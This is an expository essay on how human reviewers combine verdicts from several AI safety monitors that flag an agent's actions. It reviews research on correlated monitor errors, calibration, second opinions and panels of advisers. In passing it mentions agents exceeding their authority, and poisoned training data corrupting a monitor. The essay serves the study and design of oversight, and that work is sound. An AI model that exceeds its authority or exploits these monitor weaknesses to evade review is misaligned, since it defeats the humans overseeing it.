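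A majority vote among correlated models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Someone who could tell which model to believe on each question would do far better than the vote, though the study did not test whether anyone can. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, a panel of 21 judges worth only 2.6 votes was more accurate than any of its members.

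A company that runs several monitors has to measure how often its own monitors make the same mistakes, because the rate depends on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports this rate for four pairs of models. Of the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the pairs.

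### When a score is a probability

Monitors that report scores give more information than monitors that vote, provided the scores are calibrated, so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Calibration depends on the stream of actions as well as the monitor. If a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In a stream where 5% of actions are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of harm. The monitor still separates harmful actions from harmless ones equally well, but a reviewer who takes 0.9 literally will greatly overestimate the chance of harm.

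Even calibrated scores are hard to combine by eye. In the directory deletion described earlier, the monitors gave scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.53. If all three were independent and calibrated for a stream with 5% harmful actions, the chance of harm would be 99.8%. The first two scores are strong evidence because so few actions score that high. The third also raises the estimate slightly, even though it looks low, because it is twice the base rate. Few reviewers would work this out from the three scores. A formula that assumes independence would, but it would give an equally high probability if the monitors were copies of one another, when that probability would be wrong.

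Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to AI advice when its stated confidence is a good or bad guide to whether it is right. Their 184 participants each answered 20 difficult logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On seven it was high for wrong advice or low for right advice, and on the other five it was medium.

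Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labeled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Participants who started with a wrong answer mostly switched to right advice if it was labeled high confidence, but mostly kept their answer if it was labeled low confidence. Those who started with a right answer were also more likely to switch to wrong advice when it was labeled high confidence.

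The researchers call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but each participant saw both mixed together, from what appeared to be one system. Across all 20 puzzles, that system's labels were nearly useless. The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels whether the labels are accurate or misleading, but it does not compare a calibrated system with an uncalibrated one. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order, so differences between puzzles may explain part of the gap.

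Calibrated scores may not be the best ones to show. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled how people used AI advice in thousands of interactions, then adjusted the system's stated confidence to fit that behaviour. Overstating the confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues object that distorting confidence is risky when decisions are serious. The two results are compatible, because Vodrahalli and colleagues stretched the scores without changing their order, so higher confidence still meant that advice was more likely to be right. A monitor's scores may do little damage if they are consistently exaggerated, but they will mislead almost everyone if they are higher for harmless actions than for harmful ones.

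### The case for combining by formula

These calculations are a reason to let a formula combine the monitors' votes. A computer can easily multiply likelihood ratios and correct for correlation, which is almost impossible for a person who has ten seconds per action. Research on how people combine opinions also supports using a formula.

Many people misunderstand simple averaging. Suppose the true value is 50 and two people estimate 40 and 70. Their errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but the average of their estimates is 55, which is off by only 5. Whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, the error of their average is smaller than the average of their errors. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that people often believe averaging brings no such gain. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that people are reluctant to use averages.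 People also give their own estimates too much weight relative to others', as Tsuchiya and Baba note in their review of earlier work.

A formula needs good weights, though. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* concludes that picking the best judges usually beats averaging, but only with enough data to identify them. Without enough data, errors in the estimated weights can reduce accuracy by more than weighting improves it. This helps to explain why, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), more elaborate schemes have trouble beating a simple majority vote. Weights are easier to estimate for monitors than for human experts because a company can run monitors on any number of past actions, but enough of those actions must be harmful. Anthropic had 52 real cases of its agent exceeding its authority, which is enough to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage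 points. That is precise enough to distinguish monitor A from monitor B in the example, but not a monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions from one that catches 85%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed rule with human discretion, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. In one arrangement, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke any tie. The researchers simulated the second arrangement by recombining decisions that people had made without AI.

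The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. When the advice was wrong, people who disagreed with it rejected it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the tie-breaker. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The reported gains and losses imply that the rule would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time, as can happen in a queue full of false alarms. The rule also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

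The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

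The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, and where the person was better, adding the AI raised it by 0.46. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

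The overall loss was clearer in some periods than in others. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. But the same researchers' update of the meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss of 0.35 standard deviations in newer experiments with generative AI. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

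This evidence supports letting the combined verdict decide when it is more accurate than the reviewer, but it is less useful for deciding what to show reviewers. The experiments in the meta-analysis compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. They did not compare reviewers who see three monitors' scores with reviewers who see a single combined score.

### What the reviewer knows and the formula does not

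A formula can use only the information it is given. The reviewer may know other relevant facts, such as that the user backed up the folder this morning or that one monitor has been misfiring since its last update.

The backup is a fact about the action. If backups are ten times as common among harmless actions as among harmful ones, the reviewer can divide the odds of harm by ten, which turns a combined score of 43% into 7%. The reviewer doesn't need to see the monitors' separate scores, provided the presence of a backup is unrelated to the monitors' errors.

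The combined score is not enough when a reviewer knows that a monitor has misfired. When A and B flag an action and C does not, the formula gives an 85% chance of harm. If B's flag came from a bug, that chance falls only to 74%, but if A's did, it falls to 6%. A reviewer who knows about the bug but sees only "85%" may be unable to use that knowledge. This is the best argument for showing each monitor's result separately. It also suggests that the display should include each monitor's reason, since a score alone rarely reveals a bug.

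Extra information of this kind can be valuable, but people often combine it badly with AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the system had not used. The history made the radiologists more accurate. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the system was more accurate than 78% of them. Accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

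To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two weights:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from one's own reading

An ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and allows for any overlap between the two sources. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could only limit the AI's benefit, whereas ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. A reviewer faces the same risk when three monitors read the same transcript, and may count one piece of evidence three times.

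People also seem to vary their reliance on an algorithm too little from case to case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people give an algorithm's prediction a roughly constant weight, whether or not they have information it lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises their findings as showing that people rely on the algorithm too much when their own knowledge is valuable and too little when it is not. A reviewer with this habit would give the 85% score the same weight on the day of the bug as on any other.

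A compromise is to ask the reviewer for the missing information and use the formula to combine it with the monitors' votes. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking a forecaster what the forecast should be with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for what only the forecaster knows. In the paper's mathematical models, the second question gives more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error. A review screen could take the same approach by listing each monitor's flag with its reason, asking whether any flag has a harmless explanation, and recalculating the chance of harm from the answer.

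## A second opinion: always shown, on request, or with reasons

When a reviewer makes the final decision, a second monitor's verdict helps only if it makes the reviewer doubt the first monitor more when that monitor is wrong than when it is right. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments that tested whether second opinions do this. Online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI model's answer and, in some conditions, a second opinion. Like reviewers of flagged actions, they had to check an automated verdict against a text, but the stakes were much lower, since a correct answer earned a bonus of at most five cents.

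### Second opinions on every case

Every participant judged the same 20 reviews, of which the AI got 15 right and 5 wrong. To obtain second opinions, Lu and colleagues had 34 other workers judge the reviews without AI. They then picked three "peers" who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), three who agreed about half the time and three who agreed least (30%). In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer either alone or next to an answer from a peer in one of these groups.

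Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. With high-agreement peers, participants followed wrong AI answers 12 percentage points less often and right ones 6 points less often. On average, each person made 0.6 fewer mistakes on the five reviews the AI got wrong and 0.9 more on the fifteen it got right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

The peers' accuracy and disagreements in the table below follow from how often they agreed with right and wrong AI answers. The last two columns use Cohen's *d* to compare each group with people who saw only the AI's answer. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

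| Peers shown | Peers' own accuracy | Disagreements when the AI was right (of 15) | Disagreements when the AI was wrong (of 5) | Fall in overreliance (*d*) | Rise in underreliance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 72% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium agreement | 52% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low agreement | 42% | 10.3 | 3.7 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The low-agreement peers changed people's decisions the most, although they were less accurate than a coin toss. Lu and colleagues warn that someone could use misleading second opinions to turn people against a trustworthy AI system. A badly tuned monitor could have the same effect by accident.

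Whether second opinions are worth showing depends on how often the AI is right. If people always reacted as they did to the high-agreement peers, second opinions would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. In many queues of flagged actions, the monitor is right much less often than that, because most flags are false alarms. But a dissenting second opinion in these queues would be "not flagged", so the extra mistakes would be approvals of dangerous actions.

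The main statistical tests treat the 8,560 decisions as independent, but only 428 people made them, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. In a separate regression that allowed for differences between people and between reviews, disagreement also reduced reliance on both right and wrong answers.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another worker, and others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. All the opinions actually came from the same human peers. The stated source made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions. Overreliance fell significantly in all but one, in which the supposed second AI usually agreed with the first. That group and the one shown low-agreement opinions labeled as human were significantly less accurate than people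 who saw only the AI's answer.

This shows how people respond to the label "another AI", but not how useful a real second model would be. The studies of correlated errors suggest that a real one would probably share more of the first model's mistakes, and so would disagree less often when the first model was wrong.

### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

Disagreement made participants follow the AI less often, but it didn't make them much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. For a typical participant and review, the regression implies that disagreement from a high-agreement peer cut the chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong.

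Most of the disagreements were on reviews that the AI had right, because it had three times as many right as wrong. Even when a high-agreement peer disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 57% of the time, so a participant with no opinion of their own should have kept following it.

Even an ideal participant would have gained little from a peer's opinion. Suppose a participant was as accurate as the unaided workers, who judged 64% of reviews correctly, and made errors independent of the AI's and the peer's. The best rule would then be to override the AI only when both the participant and a high-agreement peer disagreed with it. This gives an accuracy of about 77%, compared with 75% for always following the AI. The best rule for other peers would be to ignore them.

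Participants averaged only five to eight seconds per review, too little time to read 300 words. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the peers' agreement as a rough gauge of the AI's overall accuracy, without working out who was right on each review. More careful reviewers might use a second opinion better. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the planted dangerous commands, which suggests that quick, shallow checks are common in agent review too.

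### Opinions on request

Letting people ask for a second opinion would avoid most of the harmful disagreements if they mainly wanted one when the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, 336 people saw the AI's answer, and all but a control group could press a button to see a peer's answer.

Most people never pressed the button to see the second opinion. In the high-agreement group, 31 people (34%) pressed it at least once, as did 44 (39%) in the low-agreement group. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose significantly, while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly. On this comparison, the button did no better than showing the opinion every time, except that it did not slow people down.

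People asked for a second opinion slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button asked for an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43% and 37%.

The results were more encouraging for the 31 people in the high-agreement group who asked for a second opinion at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone from the control group who was similar in characteristics such as age, education, programming knowledge and score on a short reasoning test. The people who asked followed 47% of wrong AI answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. They were right on 73% of reviews, compared with 69% for their matches, but this difference was not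 significant. In the low-agreement group, the people who asked showed less overreliance but more underreliance than their matches.

Self-selection weakens this result considerably. Participants were randomly assigned to have the button or not, but those who had it chose whether to press it. Those who pressed it had less education and less programming experience than those who didn't. Matching can correct for recorded differences like these, but not for how carefully someone read the reviews. An attentive person might both ask for more opinions and catch more of the AI's mistakes unaided. And with only 31 pairs, the lack of a significant rise in underreliance is weak evidence that there was none.

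A stronger test would separate wanting a second opinion from receiving one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes such an experiment. Participants make forecasts with one AI's advice on the screen, and in some rounds they can get a second AI's advice only by typing a code of four or six characters within ten seconds. The researchers can therefore record even failed attempts. A company could run a simpler version on planted cases by withholding the other monitors' scores from a random half of the reviewers who ask for them.

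### A dissenting model with its reasons

The peers gave an answer without a reason, so participants could only guess whom to believe. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave people a second model's reasons as well. Their 178 participants each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. The fakes came from paid writers who knew only the hotel's name and website. Participants saw a reference model's prediction for each review. On reviews in general, that model was right 87% of the time and the second model 79%. The explanations highlighted the words that contributed most to a prediction.

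Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the reference model's prediction alone;
- the prediction with the words that supported it;
- the prediction and supporting words, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and its own supporting words;
- the prediction with the reference model's evidence both for and against it, in two colours.

The reference model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. Participants who saw the dissenting model followed those wrong predictions significantly less often than participants who saw only the supporting words, and less often than those who saw one model's evidence for and against (*p* = 0.009). The benefit therefore did not come merely from seeing evidence on both sides. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

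The dissent seems to have worked mainly by cancelling the influence of the AI's advice. Another 45 people judged the reviews without any AI, and 61% of their answers were correct. Their agreement with the reference model, which they never saw, had a kappa of 0.12. Kappa rose to 0.34 with supporting words alone, but in the dissenting condition it was about as low as with no AI. Accuracy in each of the four conditions was close to that of the people without AI.

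Reingold and colleagues took all 20 reviews from the 32 test reviews on which the two models disagreed, about a tenth of the test set, and balanced them so that the reference model was right on only 60%. By the formula given earlier, people who cannot tell right advice from wrong would lose only two points of accuracy if they followed such advice ten percentage points less often. If the model were right 87% of the time, they would lose more than seven. An experiment with about 45 people per display could easily miss a two-point loss, so the finding does not show that dissent would be harmless on ordinary cases.

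However, if reviewers saw a second opinion only when the models disagreed, they would see it mostly on hard cases, like those in the experiment, where doubting the first model does less harm than on ordinary cases. Participants might also react differently if they saw one disagreement in ten cases instead of twenty disagreements in a row.

The experiment does not show whether the reasons mattered, because participants never saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words. Some participants said they simply followed whichever prediction had more highlighting. A reviewer could likewise favour the monitor that wrote the longer explanation.

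Reasons can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three may have differed in other ways.

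For a flagged deletion, this suggests that the monitor's reason should point to something the reviewer can check. "This folder contains a link to files outside the project", shown with the link itself, would be more useful than a paragraph on why the command is risky.

### The case for preserving dissent

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that systems which recommend an answer and then justify it don't suit the way people make decisions. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, then gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

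Miller's argument rests on research that describes experts as using intuition to narrow a problem to a few plausible options, then looking for evidence on each. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one option, and the usual explanation makes that worse by giving reasons for that option and against the others. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", gives evidence for and against every option and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. When it makes no recommendation, people cannot overrely on one in the usual sense, though they could still misjudge the evidence.

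Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Miller's proposal in *Towards the New XAI*. Their system calculated how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against a hypothesis. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. These results support the proposal more directly than the hotel-review experiment with the two-colour display, which still gave people a prediction to follow.

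Miller recommends this approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Those conditions hold for a security team investigating a paused agent, but not for a programmer answering fifty permission prompts in a session.

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) propose a framework for medical AI in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* and argue for keeping the separate answers of many models. They argue that a combined answer treats disagreement as noise, although it may reflect real uncertainty or one model's specialised knowledge. In their invented example, four models suggest four different diagnoses for a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. The model trained on data from the region suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease. A doctor who saw only a single model's answer, viral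 myocarditis, might never consider it.

Their prototype gave the same cases to more than 30 language models and grouped the diagnoses by how many models supported them. A diagnosis was "primary" if at least 30% of the models gave it, "alternative" if 10–29% did, and "minority" if fewer did. In an interview, Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi reports that consensus ranged from about 48% on complex cases to over 90% on well-established diagnoses, and that low-consensus cases more often involved rare or regional diseases.

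All the cases were synthetic, and Abtahi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, safety or usefulness to doctors. Because they had little information about how the models were trained, they inferred the models' likely biases from details such as release date and country of origin. The main unknown is how often a minority diagnosis is right. If one in three is right, doctors should see them all, but if only one in three hundred is, showing them will mostly lead doctors to order needless tests and learn to ignore the display.

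The argument is also stronger for diagnosis than for approving an action. A minority diagnosis can suggest a disease the doctor had not thought of, but a reviewer already knows that blocking is an option, so nearly all the value of a dissenting "block" lies in the reason behind it. Abtahi gives one argument that applies directly to monitors. If someone corrupts one model's training data, differently trained models are unlikely to have the same flaw, so a sudden disagreement may expose the tampering.

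Abtahi and colleagues accept that many separate answers could overwhelm a doctor, so they propose showing only the consensus and its uncertainty, with minority views one click away. When disagreement is high, the full range of answers would appear automatically. In the film-review experiment, about two thirds of the people who could ask for a second opinion never did, so doctors may not click to see the minority views. Showing the full range automatically avoids that problem, but only if high-disagreement cases are rare enough for people to give each one some attention.

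### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the advice can also keep it from taking over their decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

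The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations. One group answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. Another saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the groups that saw them immediately was also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

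Together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. Miller describes the reduction as slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. Because the main comparison combines the three designs, it does not isolate the effect of answering first.

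Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so these designs may do least for the reviewers who most need them. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) adapts these techniques to writing with AI-generated text. In that setting, people would have to write a draft before seeing the AI's, which is much more work than choosing an ingredient.

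A 30-second wait on each of the roughly 811 disagreements estimated earlier for Claude Code's two stages would add up to almost seven hours and catch at most about one dangerous action. Forcing makes more sense for a few consequential cases, such as when monitors that examine different evidence disagree about an irreversible deletion.

People who record their own answer first may still use the advice poorly. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with several AI advisers also answered first, and the advisers still influenced their final decisions. Berger and colleagues had a second person settle disagreements without seeing the AI's answer. They attribute the advantage of this arrangement to people's difficulty in telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The arrangement was still more accurate in almost all comparisons in which the AI also explained its answer. A company could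 copy it by sending a reviewer's disagreement with the monitors to a colleague who sees neither verdict, though this would require a second review.

Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people who saw advice still declined only 7% of the time, though they overrode the AI more often and were more accurate. For flagged actions, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "investigate further", which is often the right response when monitors disagree. Reviewers may choose it more often if the screen offers it before showing any verdict.

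## Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

In the film-review experiment, a second opinion made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba tested larger panels. They had 348 crowd workers make predictions with the help of AI advisers. In the study of panel size, 260 of the workers had one, three or five advisers. The other 88 had three advisers with human names and faces. Participants saw each adviser's answer and reasons, much as a reviewer would on a per-monitor display, but they judged short profiles of people instead of agents' actions.

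### How the experiment worked

Each participant worked on one of three tasks, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each task had 50 cases, each described by 7 to 11 facts, such as age, occupation or number of earlier offences.

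The advisers were decision trees, simple models that predict by applying a series of tests to the facts. For each task, Tsuchiya and Baba found 30 to 36 trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, then drew each participant's advisers from them at random. Every adviser was therefore 70% accurate, but different advisers could be wrong on different cases. A language model turned the three facts that most influenced each prediction into a short explanation.

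Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read the advice, one adviser at a time. After each explanation, they had to select the facts it relied on, to show that they had read it. Finally, they answered and rated their confidence again. They learned the correct answers to three practice cases but got no feedback on the 50 main ones.

### Accuracy by panel size

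Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was about 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, a significant difference. In the dating task, the median rose from about 64% to 68%. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one in either task, although the dating result came close (*p* = 0.064). Panel size had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending.

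These gains are small compared with what participants could have achieved by following the advice. Anyone who always followed a single adviser would have scored exactly 70%, more than the typical participant in the dating task scored even with three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five.

The trees' errors were probably not independent. The reported rates of agreement between participants and advisers imply that panels of three were unanimous in roughly half to two thirds of cases, whereas independent advisers with the same accuracy would be unanimous in 37%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) proposes treating unusually few split panels as a sign of shared errors, but warns that easy cases can also make splits less frequent.

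Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that there is an optimal panel size. The evidence for this is weak, because each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 participants. Finding no significant difference between five advisers and one does not show that five are worse than three. Participants with five advisers also had to read 250 explanations, each followed by a check, in a session without breaks. Fatigue may have cancelled out any benefit from the two extra advisers.

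No group saw only the majority's answer, so the higher accuracy with three advisers could have come from seeing how they voted or from a majority of three usually being more accurate than one adviser. A designer choosing between separate scores and a combined score needs to know which explanation is right.

### When one of three advisers dissents

How the advisers voted affected participants' decisions more than the number of advisers did. The table shows how participants responded when their first answer differed from the majority of a panel of three.

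| | Advisers' votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct majority | 3–0 | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| | 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 3–0 | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| | 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, participants were less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task, they accepted 44 fewer corrections per 100 disputes in which the majority was right, and kept 39 more correct answers per 100 in which it was wrong. Dissent therefore improves accuracy in this task only if the majority is wrong in more than 53% of disputes. In the other two tasks, the threshold is about 40%.

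Participants did not become much better at recognising which majorities were right. In the income task, they switched to 46% of correct 2–1 majorities and 40% of wrong ones, and to 90% of correct unanimous panels and 79% of wrong ones. In the reoffending task, they switched slightly more often to unanimous panels that were wrong (58%) than to those that were right (54%).

The figures for panels that were unanimous but wrong are unreliable because there were few such cases. In the reoffending task, the share of correct answers that participants kept after seeing these panels had a standard deviation of 0.51, about as large as it can be for a share between 0 and 1. So nearly every participant must have kept either all or none of their correct answers, probably because most had only one or two such cases.

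Comparing unanimous and split panels also means comparing different cases. Tsuchiya and Baba used each tree's own prediction as its vote rather than assigning the votes. The trees tend to agree on easy cases, and a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. Participants seem to have found many of the split cases harder before they saw any advice. In the income task, their initial confidence averaged 3.47 on cases where the panel split and 3.90 on the others. Some of their reluctance to follow a split panel may therefore reflect the case itself or the lower accuracy of a 2–1 majority. Mishra and colleagues ruled out the accuracy explanation in their experiment by making advice equally accurate whether or not its parts agreed.

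### Four to one and three to two

When a panel of five split 4–1, participants' accuracy rose significantly above that of their first answers in all three tasks, but after a 3–2 split it did not change significantly in any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba's explanation is that a lone dissenter relieves the pressure to conform, while a nearly even split confuses people. Sasahara and colleagues' statistical model suggests a simpler explanation. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin matters. With *p* as each adviser's accuracy,

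odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^margin

When each adviser is 70% accurate, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. A 3–2 majority is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser, while a 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time. The table compares these probabilities with how often participants who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

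| Advisers' votes | Chance that the majority is right, if advisers are independent | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants switched more often when the margin was larger, as they should have. If errors are independent, someone who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with a 3–2 majority should put the chance that the majority is right at only 57%, so keeping their own answer lowers their expected accuracy only slightly. Sasahara and colleagues likewise note that trusting the advice less can be a calibrated response to narrow splits in general.

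The flat accuracy after 3–2 votes is also weak evidence of confusion. Under the same assumptions, always following the majority would raise accuracy by six points, from 64% to 70%. Someone who switched in 30% of their disagreements with the majority, without knowing who was right, would gain less than two points, and a study could easily miss a gain that small in a group of about 30 people.

The margin does not explain everything, though. Participants followed 4–1 majorities less often than 3–0 majorities despite the same margin, especially in the reoffending and dating tasks. Similarly, accuracy rose after 2–1 votes but not after 3–2 votes. Visible dissent may therefore have made participants less willing to follow the majority than they should have been. But the panels of three and five had different participants and split on different cases.

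Participants' confidence changed roughly in line with the vote margin. In every task, they became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after 2–1 votes. Their confidence did not change significantly after 4–1 votes, which also had a single dissenter. It fell after 3–2 votes in the income and reoffending tasks.

### Did people conform?

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat the majority's view as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along with it to fit in. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both occurred, alongside simple vote counting. Informational conformity is hard to separate from vote counting. It is often sensible, and is a problem only when people give the votes too much weight.

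Evidence for normative conformity is weak. Some participants wrote that repeated opinions felt pressuring, but average pressure ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0-to-6 scale and did not rise consistently with panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

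In the study with names and faces, the 88 participants had three advisers with photographs, human names and a conversational style. They were about as accurate and as reliant on the advice as people with three ordinary advisers. This is further evidence against a strong desire to fit in, which should have had more effect when the advisers seemed human. Ratings of confusion were also low and did not differ significantly by panel size, but they covered the whole session, so they might have missed confusion limited to 3–2 votes.

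Social pressure may matter more when there is no right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which presented the same arguments in every condition. People changed their opinions more with several agents than with one, and reported more pressure to agree. Five agents had no more influence than three, and more participants moved away from the agents' position when there were five.

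In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) avoided the problem of naturally occurring splits by assigning agreement at random. Their 127 participants discussed factual statements, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and questions of preference with three AI agents. For some participants, all three agents argued against their initial view, while for others, one agent opposed it and two supported it.

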